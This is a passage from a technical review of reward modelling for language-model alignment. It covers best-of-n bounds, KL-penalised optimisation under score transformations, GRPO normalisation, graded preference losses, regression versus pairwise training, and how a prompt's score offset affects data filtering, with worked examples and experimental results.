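Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply a similar idea to the theory of best-of-n. Earlier work measured a reward model's error as the squared difference between its scores and the true rewards, and concluded that best-of-n was suboptimal. Sriraman and Block object that doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n picks. They instead use a win-rate error, which is the probability that the learned score and the true reward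 disagree about which of two responses drawn from the starting policy is better. A tie under only one of them counts as half a disagreement. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the scores doesn't change this error.

More fundamentally, people who hold this view question whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the order it implies, if all the evidence about quality consists of comparisons. This doubt is most persuasive when each pair has a single label. Repeated judgements of the same pair also show how often each response is preferred, which is more information than a ranking gives. Even if these frequencies fit the Bradley–Terry model, though, they need not measure value.

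Sriraman and Block then ask how far the win rate of best-of-n can fall short of that of some better policy. If ε is the win-rate error, their upper bound has two parts. One depends on how much the better policy relies on responses that the starting policy rarely writes, and it shrinks as n grows. The other grows with n and is proportional to

n × ε × log(1/ε).

The factor n appears because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. A rare response that the reward model overrates can therefore do up to n times as much damage. With an error of 1%, and ignoring a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, this part of the bound passes 1 at n = 22, which makes the bound useless because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1.

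When n is chosen well, no other way of selecting from the same kind of samples has a much better worst-case guarantee, but too large an n still leads to overoptimisation. To address this, Sriraman and Block choose at random from the top slice of the samples, say the best tenth, instead of always taking the top one. This method also needs only the ranking of the samples, and drawing more of them no longer makes the guarantee worse.

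But they also prove that a small win-rate error puts no limit on the loss in expected reward. A reward model can make mistakes on only a tiny share of responses and still cause an arbitrarily large average loss if enough is at stake in those cases. Someone who doubts that numerical rewards exist can dismiss this loss as meaningless, but anyone who thinks that some mistakes are far worse than others, as in the Pell Grant example, has to take it seriously.

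### What a KL penalty does with the scores

Sun and colleagues write that a monotonic transformation of the reward "won't affect optimization results". This is true of best-of-n with a single reward model but not of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the best possible policy has an exact formula.

For one prompt, training maximises the average of s(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the responses that the policy π writes. Define

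π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

s(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for the score turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*),

where KL(π, π*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the optimum. For any two responses,

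π*(A|x)/π*(B|x) = [π₀(A|x)/π₀(B|x)] × exp((s(x, A) − s(x, B))/β).

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. Multiplying all the scores by k has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by k, so a developer can correct for an overall scale by tuning β. But the same β applies to every prompt, so if a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely on coding prompts as on others, the penalty is in effect half as strong for coding.

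A nonlinear transformation changes the ratios between score gaps, and no choice of β can undo that. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write any of three responses:

| Scores | β | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 100, 101, 102 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |
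| 0, 1, 10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

With β = 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the two lower-scoring responses a third of the probability between them, while scores of 0, 1 and 10 give them almost none. Raising β to 5 for the second set restores the ratio between the best and worst responses' probabilities to what it was with the first set, but the middle response then has about half the probability it had with the first set. Best-of-3 would return the best response 70% of the time with either set of scores.

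The ranking view becomes correct again as β approaches zero, because the optimal policy then writes only the top-scoring response. Developers use the penalty precisely to avoid going that far. (Score gaps also affect how fast the policy learns, which this formula leaves out.)

### An early test of transformed scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used the formula in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* to argue that raw Bradley–Terry scores put too much weight on improving responses that are already good. If one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, few readers would notice the difference between them. But their scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1 training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten.

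They proposed replacing each score with log sigmoid(score − reference score). This increasing function preserves the ranking of responses to a prompt, but it flattens out above the reference, which reduces the factor of 10 to 1.01. For helpfulness, they set the reference at roughly the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on the same prompt.

In reinforcement learning experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed scores produced higher win rates than the raw scores at every distance from the starting policy. The policies also relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as the formula predicts, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made results worse because each prompt's arbitrary offset determined where the curve flattened.

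The raw and transformed scores ranked the responses to each prompt identically but led to different policies. This is direct evidence against the view that only the ranking matters in reinforcement learning. It also doesn't support reading the gaps between raw scores as utilities, since compressing those gaps helped.

Transformations can even affect best-of-n when developers add up the scores of several reward models. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference answers 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats them 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The two responses have the same total raw score, but the balanced response has the higher total after the log-sigmoid transformation.

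### Normalising scores within a group

Some training algorithms rescale the scores before using them. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero model, samples several responses to each prompt and replaces each score with

(score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean of a prompt's scores and dividing by their standard deviation removes each prompt's offset and scale but keeps the relative spacing of the scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 100, 110 and 120. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 have the same ranking but become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, so training discourages the middle response instead of treating it as neutral.

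In a group of two, the better response always gets 1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or 10. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO uses only the order of the responses when groups are this size, but not when they are larger. They also show that for very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is equivalent to multiplying β, the weight of the penalty, by that standard deviation. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where all the responses score about the same, and it weakens further as the policy settles on one answer.

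Training on the order alone can magnify meaningless differences in score. If a prompt has two equally likely answers whose scores differ by 0.01, and β is 0.04 (a common default at the time), the ordinary KL-penalised formula gives the higher-scoring answer a final probability of 56%. Vojnovic and Yun's formula for GRPO with groups of two gives it 98%. Part of this difference comes from GRPO's penalty, which is not quite the usual one. But the GRPO figure would still be 98% if the gap were 10, while the ordinary formula would give almost 100%. If the reward model's small margins are mostly noise, training on the order alone gives that noise as much influence as a large and reliable difference.

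### Reinforcement learning from ranks

A developer who trusts only the order of the scores can still use a KL penalty by first turning the order into numbers. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with a win rate, the probability that the response outscores a random response from the starting policy to the same prompt. If ties count as half a win, the win rates in the three-response example are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 for both sets of scores, so both sets lead to the same policy. Estimating the win rates requires sampling extra responses.

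Training on these numbers with a KL penalty gives the best trade-off between the policy's overall win rate and its distance from the starting policy. In experiments, Balashankar and colleagues found that this method matched or beat established methods on win rate and reduced exploitation of the reward model.

Using the logarithm of the win rate instead reproduces best-of-n. If no two responses tie, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with win rate w by n × w^(n−1). The KL-penalised optimum multiplies it by a factor proportional to exp(log(w)/β) = w^(1/β). The two agree when β = 1/(n − 1), so best-of-16 corresponds to a β of about 0.07.

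Both versions start from the same ranking but weight improvements differently. Raising the win rate from 10% to 20% counts as much as raising it from 80% to 90% if the policy maximises the plain win rate, but about six times as much if it maximises its logarithm. The ranking is no reason to prefer either version, so the developer has to decide what the policy should maximise.

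## The view that comparisons should be supplemented with ratings

Supporters of this view argue that recording only "A is better than B" discards information the annotator has. Most annotators can also say how much better A is and whether either response is any good, but the pairwise loss uses neither judgment.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, mostly from NVIDIA, let annotators mark both responses as invalid and excluded those judgements from training. Their annotator instructions include an example prompt that asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One response gives 8 p.m. and the other 10 p.m., but the right answer is early the next morning. An annotator who had to choose would pick one of them, and the pairwise loss would then raise the score of a wrong answer.

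Such pairs can be common. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, says that both responses were unsafe in 35% of its safety comparisons and both were safe in another 47%. Meta added a term to the safety reward model's loss that trained it to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. Pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that scored below a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Pairwise accuracy can miss this kind of improvement because it doesn't compare scores with a threshold.

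### Subtracting a target margin

Meta's annotators also graded the strength of each preference on a four-level scale. To use these grades, Meta subtracted a target margin m inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log sigmoid(margin − m).

The target is larger when the preference is stronger. Meta tried one set of small targets and one set of large ones, and measured the helpfulness model's accuracy at each level of preference strength.

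| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small targets | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large targets | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy without targets | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with small targets | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with large targets | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

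Overall accuracy rose by at most half a percentage point. The gain reached 1.6 points on the clearest pairs, which Meta considers most important for improving the chat model. But target margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, especially when the margins were large. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this change.

Target margins also make it harder to read a margin as a measure of agreement. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer A, 30% prefer B, and all of them give the same grade. The expected loss at a margin of d in favour of A is

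−0.7 log sigmoid(d − m) − 0.3 log sigmoid(−d − m).

Without a target, the best margin is 0.85, as before. A target of 1 raises it to 1.43, and a target of 3 raises it to 3.29. Anyone who still read the margin as log-odds would take 3.29 to mean that 96% of people prefer A.

Targets can also come from separate ratings of the two responses. In an example from Lambert, ratings of 5 and 2 give a target of 3. *UltraFeedback* (2023) also used the difference between ratings, but rescaled it to at most 1 because the datasets it combined had different rating scales. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) used GPT-4 instead of people to grade the pairs. Training with these grades raised accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set from 60.8% to 61.7%.

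Qin and colleagues also proposed a version that needs no grades. It uses the model's average margin in each training batch as the target for every pair below that average. This target can't replace what the annotator knew, because two responses of nearly equal quality get the same target as a pair that the model has scored badly wrong.

Meta later dropped target margins because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta still asked annotators to grade their preferences, but it used the grades as a filter, training only on pairs in the top two levels. One reason to filter is that labels on close pairs are less reliable. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed less on such pairs, and that the final helpfulness model got only 54.7% of the closest ones right. But close pairs became more common as Meta's chat models improved, so a filter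 like this may discard a growing share of the data.

Lambert reports that most developers reduce graded data to "chosen" and "rejected", and that no way of using the grades has become standard.

### Multiplying the loss by preference strength

Meta's filter gives every pair a weight of either one or zero. Wang and colleagues use the grades as weights instead:

loss = −k log sigmoid(margin),

where k is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is equivalent to including the strongest pairs in the data three times.

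The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is sigmoid(margin − m) − 1 with a target margin m and k × [sigmoid(margin) − 1] with scaling by k. For a pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 1, a rating of "slightly better" (strength 1) gives a derivative of size 0.500 with a target margin and 0.269 with scaling. A rating of "much better" (strength 3) gives 0.881 and 0.807. The table also shows the sizes for this pair at two other margins.

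| Margin | Plain loss | Target margin, strength 1 | Target margin, strength 3 | Scaling, strength 1 | Scaling, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.807 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 2.858 |

When the preferred response already scores 3 points higher, a target margin of 3 still pushes the scores apart with a weight of 0.5, while the scaled loss has almost stopped pushing. When the preferred response scores 3 points lower, the target hardly changes the weight, which can't exceed 1, but scaling triples it. A target margin mainly affects how far apart correctly ranked responses end up, while scaling mainly affects which mistakes training corrects first. Wang and colleagues also expect scaling to help with noisy labels, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which get the smallest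 weight.

Scaling could also help in the Pell Grant example, where most users slightly dislike information that a minority badly needs. Suppose that the 20% of users from low-income families call the answer with the information "much better", and that everyone else has only slight preferences. The weighted vote for including the information is then 0.215 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.815, against 0.585 for leaving it out. The ideal margin changes from −0.34 to log(0.815/0.585) = 0.33, so the reward model now gives the more useful answer the higher score. This improvement is limited because the maximum grade is 3, however much someone cares.

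Data cleaning can easily undo this benefit. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements of most pairs, kept the three most similar and averaged them. If three annotators slightly prefer one answer and a fourth strongly prefers the other, this procedure throws out the strong preference as an outlier.

### Predicting ratings directly

A regression reward model learns from ratings of single responses and doesn't need comparisons. Its usual loss is the squared error,

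loss = average of (s(x, y) − rating)².

Training on ratings gives every response its own target, so the loss fixes both the zero point and the scale of the scores. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, helpfulness runs from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and a predicted score of 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt. A developer can therefore keep only the responses that score above some threshold, which pairwise scores don't allow. The best pairwise model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on a standard benchmark, and a response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one.

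The main objection to ratings is that annotators use the scale differently. Suppose a lenient annotator adds one point to every rating. The extra point cancels when that annotator compares two responses, but it is noise for a regression model trained on the ratings. Ratings are also coarse. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

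Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After cleaning, kappa was 0.878 for the graded preferences and 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings, which supports the claim that people compare more consistently than they rate. But part of the advantage comes from dropping pairs with an average preference of zero. With those pairs kept, kappa for the graded preferences is 0.843. Before any cleaning it was only 0.489, so graded preferences are noisy too.

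### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Earlier comparisons of regression and pairwise training used different data for each, so it was hard to tell whether the method or the data caused a difference in results. Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and pairwise preferences for the same prompts and responses. After cleaning, they had 6,766 preference pairs for training. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

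The best regression model predicted only helpfulness and scored 93.0. A version that predicted five attributes, including correctness and verbosity, scored 92.4. Training for the pairwise models started from either the language model or the helpfulness regression model.

| Pairwise training | Starting from the language model | Continuing from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
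| Target margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the scores of 93.0 and 92.7 that the choice between regression and pairwise training matters little, as long as the loss makes full use of the annotations. But using the grades is not enough, because the target margin also used them and did no better than the plain loss when training started from the language model.

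The best result came from using both kinds of label, with regression first and the scaled pairwise loss second. The reverse order scored 92.2. When the second stage used pairs derived from the ratings instead of real comparisons, the model scored 92.9, slightly below the regression model it started from, so the real comparisons seem to have supplied information that the ratings lacked. This is evidence for adding ratings to comparisons rather than using ratings alone.

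The differences are small, however. With 2,985 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of about half a point. The researchers also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, which somewhat inflates all the scores. The methods weren't exactly matched either, since the regression models made two passes through their data and the pairwise models made one.

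Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When the team kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, the best model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used all the judgements of each pair, rather than only the three most similar, it fell to 92.3.

### Learning the thresholds between grades

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that target margins and loss scaling aren't based on a model of how people assign grades. Without such a model, a developer can't know whether "much better" should count as 3, 2 or 10, and has to choose new numbers whenever the grades change. They make the same objection to soft labels, which replace each grade with a preset probability, such as 95% for the strongest and 65% for the weakest.

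Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that an annotator perceives the score difference d with some logistic error, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and reports the grade whose range contains the perceived value. Thresholds separate the grades. If a grade covers the range from a to b, its probability is

P(grade) = sigmoid(b − d) − sigmoid(a − d).

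The loss is the negative log probability of the grade the annotator gave. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the network. With a single threshold at zero, there would be only two grades, "better" and "worse", and the formula would reduce to the Bradley–Terry model.

For example, suppose "about equal" covers the range from −0.5 to 0.5, "slightly better" covers 0.5 to 1.5, "better" covers 1.5 to 3, and "much better" covers everything above 3. If response A scores 1 point more than B, the model predicts the following judgements.

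| Judgement | Probability |
|---|---|
| A much better | 12% |
| A better | 26% |
| A slightly better | 24% |
| About equal | 20% |
| B better, by any amount | 18% |

The top grade has no upper threshold, so its probability is sigmoid(d − 3), and the loss is the same as Meta's with a target margin of 3, except that training learns the 3. For a lower grade such as "slightly better", the probability is highest in the middle of its range, at d = 1, so the loss pushes the scores closer together if the gap is larger than that. The plain, target-margin and scaled losses always push them further apart, even when the annotator saw only a slight difference. Ties also get their own range, so developers don't have to drop or split them.

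The method still requires an arbitrary choice. If the model already places every training pair in the right range, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 reduces the loss, so training has no finite solution. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds, whose weight they had to tune for each model and dataset.

### How well the learned thresholds work

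Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two NVIDIA datasets, and tested each on two benchmarks. Their best method makes the thresholds symmetric, so that "much better" and "much worse" are equally far from zero. It came first in seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and averaged 71.1% accuracy. Loss scaling averaged 69.4%, target margins 69.1% and soft labels 66.8%.

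Two other versions with learned thresholds averaged 68.0% and 67.6%, below both scaling and target margins, so learning the thresholds does not guarantee better rankings. Each result comes from a single training run, and the comparison leaves out the plain pairwise loss. Scaling did about as well as target margins here, but clearly better in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

The evidence is stronger for predicting the grades themselves. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the best method predicted the correct grade out of seven possible grades 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best model trained with an older method, with thresholds fitted to its scores afterwards, got 16.1% exactly right and 48.7% within one grade. Overfitting may explain part of the gap, because all the models were trained for five passes through the data, and Wang and colleagues found that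 pairwise models overfit after one.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordinal model reduced the severity of errors by 87%, but this result is harder to interpret because they compared raw scores. When the plain pairwise model ranked a RewardBench pair incorrectly, the rejected response outscored the chosen one by 3.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the ordinal model. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps the ordinal model's scores small, and dividing all of the plain model's scores by eight would produce a similar reduction without changing any rankings. The ordinal model did make fewer mistakes, 282 compared with 433, and that comparison doesn't depend on the scale.

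The researchers also tested the effect of wrong grades by moving every training label up or down one grade at random, stopping at the ends of the scale. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing half the labels with random ones reduced it to 75.7%. Afsharrad and colleagues present the first result as robustness to noise, but it also suggests that exact grades add little to ranking accuracy. A shift of one grade makes the recorded strength of a preference less accurate and can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference.

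### Giving the scores a fixed range

The ordinal model still learns only from comparisons, so its scores can't show whether a response is good in itself. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds this information by giving each response a coarse label of good, normal or bad. The reward model is a language model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The probability that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's, and each response's final score is the average rating under its distribution.

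Limiting scores to a fixed range doesn't make them absolute, because training on comparisons alone pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, even if both are good. The quality labels counteract this by steering bad responses towards ratings of 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. The researchers set these ranges by hand, so the objection to hand-picked numbers applies here too. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad responses selected by experts, adding the labels moved most scores into the intended ranges.

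The quality labels also improved rankings in a role-play test with 500 questions and five to ten responses to each. Training used 31,000 labelled role-play examples and a similar amount of general preference data without quality labels. Pairwise accuracy was 73.8% for the plain pairwise loss, 75.3% with a target margin and 75.8% for the new method with quality labels. The new method had a larger lead in avoiding bad answers. The response it scored highest was not bad 59.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the target margin and 54.3% for the plain loss.

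On general benchmarks, the labels raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a test of factual and mathematical correctness but lowered it on RewardBench for all four model sizes. The researchers suspect that label quality explains the mixed results, because an AI system labeled the general data with only simple manual correction, whereas humans labeled the role-play data more carefully.

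## Does it matter that the scores have no fixed zero?

The pairwise loss doesn't fix each prompt's offset, so a 5 on one prompt could mean the same as a −2 on another. How much this matters depends on which scores a developer compares.

### Where an offset can change the result

An offset affects only decisions that compare a score with something that doesn't share the offset, such as a fixed threshold or a score on another prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) sorts several uses of reward models by whether an offset affects them, and the table below adds a few more.

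| Use of the scores | Can an offset change the result? |
|---|---|
| Choosing between responses to one prompt, including best-of-n | No |
| Finding the best policy under a KL penalty | No |
| Comparing language models by average score on the same prompts | No |
| Comparing language models by average score on different prompts | Yes |
| Keeping the top-scoring 30% of a dataset with many prompts | Yes |
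| Accepting every response above a fixed threshold | Yes |
| Taking the lowest or median score from several reward models | Yes |

The lack of a fixed zero may or may not matter for routing, which means sending each prompt to one of several language models. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) trained one predictor per language model to estimate, from the prompt alone, the average score its responses would get. Their router picks the model with the highest prediction after subtracting a penalty for computing cost. It compares predictions for the same prompt, so a shared offset cancels. The offset cancels exactly if the predictors learn from the same prompts, because the method they used, ridge regression, is linear in the training scores.

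The offset matters more in a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and moves on to an expensive one only if the first answer scores below a threshold. If the offset is too low, the cascade can waste money on an easy prompt, and if it is too high, the cascade can accept a bad answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends an extra calibration step that converts scores into probabilities for routing and safety checks. But a conversion that uses only the score can't correct for offsets between prompts, because it gives equal scores the same probability whatever the prompt. It would need information about the prompt too. And if higher scores always convert to higher probabilities, a filter that keeps the top 30% will keep the same responses as before.

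### A filter with two prompts

Suppose a developer has two responses to a tax question and two to a cooking question, and wants to keep the best two of the four. Three reward models differ only in the offset they give the tax question. The ratings, out of 4, show how good the responses really are.

| Response | Rating | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, chosen | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
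| Tax, rejected | 2 | −1 | 2 | 9 |
| Cooking, chosen | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooking, rejected | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average rating of the two kept | | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

All three models have a margin of 2 on both questions, so they have the same loss (0.127) and perfect pairwise accuracy. But filtering with model 1 keeps the worst of the four responses (the rejected cooking response) and removes the best (the chosen tax response).

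Subtracting each prompt's average score fixes the filter here, but only because each question has one response worth keeping. All three models then give the chosen responses 1 and the rejected ones −1, so the filter keeps the right two. If the tax responses should have scored 4 and 3 and the cooking responses 2 and 1, the filter should keep both tax responses. After the subtraction, it would still keep one response to each question, and the kept responses would average 3 instead of 3.5 on the original scale.

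### How developers set the zero

The oldest method shifts all the scores by a single constant. Stiennon and colleagues chose the constant so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same with responses written by labellers. A positive score then roughly means "better than the average reference". But because the constant is the same for every prompt, it doesn't correct differences in offset between prompts. In the example above, each model would still keep the same two responses.

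Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set the zero during training by adding a squared penalty to the pairwise loss:

loss = average of { −log sigmoid(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected)) + η [s(x, chosen) + s(x, rejected)]² },

where η is a small positive number. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source training library, describes this penalty as an option that is off by default, and uses 0.01 in its example. At that value, scores of 3 and 1 incur a penalty of 0.16, scores of 103 and 101 a penalty of 416, and scores of 1 and −1 none. The margin is 2 in all three cases.

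Eisenstein and colleagues needed the penalty because they were combining several reward models. Suppose three models give responses A and B scores of 3 and 1, 13 and 11, and −7 and −5. Two of the three score A higher. A cautious developer who takes the lowest score for each response gets −7 for A and −5 for B, so picks B. The third model has the lowest offset, so its scores alone determine every such choice. If each model's scores are first centred on zero, A and B tie on the lowest score, and A wins on the median. Averaging the three models' scores avoids this problem because the offsets add the same amount to both averages.

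But the penalty has the same drawback as subtracting each prompt's average score. It pulls the average score of every labelled pair towards zero, even if both responses are excellent or both are terrible.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a slightly different penalty, on the square of each score. (Their formula has a minus sign in front of it, which would reward large scores and is presumably a misprint.) For any two scores a and b,

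a² + b² = ½(a + b)² + ½(a − b)².

The first term is Eisenstein's penalty, up to a constant factor. The second term penalises the margin, so this version restrains both the scale of the scores and their zero point.

### Subtracting each prompt's average made filters worse

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested centring on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Each prompt has four responses, and one annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A reward model scored all 1,512 responses, a filter kept the top 30% (454 responses), and the researchers averaged the ratings of those kept. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

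They did this for six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first with the raw scores and then with centred ones. To centre the scores, they had two small language models write twelve more responses to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of those twelve from the score of each rated response. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged.

| Reward model | Training labels | Average rating kept, raw scores | Change after centring | Kept responses replaced |
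|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

Centring made the filter worse for all six models. For the first Skywork model, it removed about three quarters of the improvement over random selection. This drop in performance appeared whether the filter kept 10% of the responses or 70%.

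The reason is that some prompts really have better responses than others. About a quarter of the variation in the HelpSteer ratings lies between prompts, and centring removes the information the scores carry about that variation. Depending on the model, the centred filter took 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated.

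Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also examined why selecting by raw score fell short of the best possible selection. Taking the ideal number of responses from each prompt, while keeping each model's ranking within the prompt, would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Fixing the rankings as well would have added at most another 0.055 points. For this filter, most of the possible improvement was in comparing responses across prompts, which the pairwise loss ignores and pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

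Results on two other tasks were similar. On news summaries, judged by how many key facts they included, centring hurt five of the six models, although the drop was clear for only four. On instructions that a program can check, centring reduced the share of kept responses that followed the instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models.

The size of the loss depends on which model writes the extra responses. With six responses per prompt from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, the losses on HelpSteer ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points, and the smallest was not clearly different from zero. The average score of a few extra responses only roughly estimates a prompt's offset, and it also reflects how well the models that wrote them handle the prompt. The experiment is evidence against this kind of centring, but a better estimate of the arbitrary part of the offset might still help.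 Subtracting only a fraction of the average didn't help. When the researchers used half of the prompts to choose the fraction, the best choice was nearly always zero.

### Training on each prompt's average rating

If information about the prompt's average helps a filter, training could supply it directly. For the responses to one prompt, let e be the score minus the rating. The squared error of a regression model then splits into two parts:

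average of e² = average of (e − mean e)² + (mean e)².

The first part measures errors in the score gaps between responses. The second is the squared difference between the prompt's average score and its average rating. Adding the same offset to all of the prompt's scores changes only the second part, so a loss without that part doesn't determine the offset, and neither does the pairwise loss.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with both parts, with the first part alone, and with average ratings shuffled among the prompts. They trained five models of each kind at each size and tested them on 1,123 new prompts, again keeping the top 30% of responses.

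| Training | Average rating kept, 1.7B | Pairwise accuracy, 1.7B | Average rating kept, 0.6B | Pairwise accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 3.345 | 0.753 | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| Shuffled averages | 3.234 | 0.747 | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| No averages | 3.226 | 0.761 | 3.202 | 0.742 |

At both sizes, the models trained without averages had the highest pairwise accuracy. But the responses they kept were worse than those kept by the models with correct averages, by 0.118 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.095 at 0.6 billion. The models with correct averages kept better responses in all five runs at each size. On these prompts, random selection gives 2.850 and perfect selection 3.808, so the larger models achieved about 52% of the possible improvement with correct averages and 39% without them. The accuracy differences are less than one percentage point, so they are weak evidence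 that averages harm ranking. But a developer who picked the model with the highest accuracy would have gotten a worse filter.

The models trained without averages still learned from the size of the rating gaps, which the pairwise loss doesn't use, so a second experiment included the pairwise loss itself. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested them on the 378 HelpSteer prompts. When used as filters, the full regression model kept responses with an average rating of 3.222, compared with 3.042 for the pairwise model. When the models chose the best of four responses to the same prompt, the regression model's lead shrank from 0.180 points to 0.016, too small to distinguish from zero.

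The free offset probably doesn't fully explain that difference. Regression without averages also leaves the offset free but still scored 3.162, so dropping the averages accounts for only a third of the gap. The researchers also tuned the training settings separately for the two models, so the loss may not be the only difference between them. Giving the pairwise model target margins based on the ratings raised its score only slightly, to 3.072.

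### How an unconstrained offset can be useful

These results are puzzling because centring should have helped if the offsets were arbitrary. Three of the six released models learned only from comparisons, so their loss never rewarded a useful offset. Yet centring hurt them at least as much as it hurt nearly all the models trained on ratings. It also lowered the result by 0.159 points for a set of regression models trained without averages.

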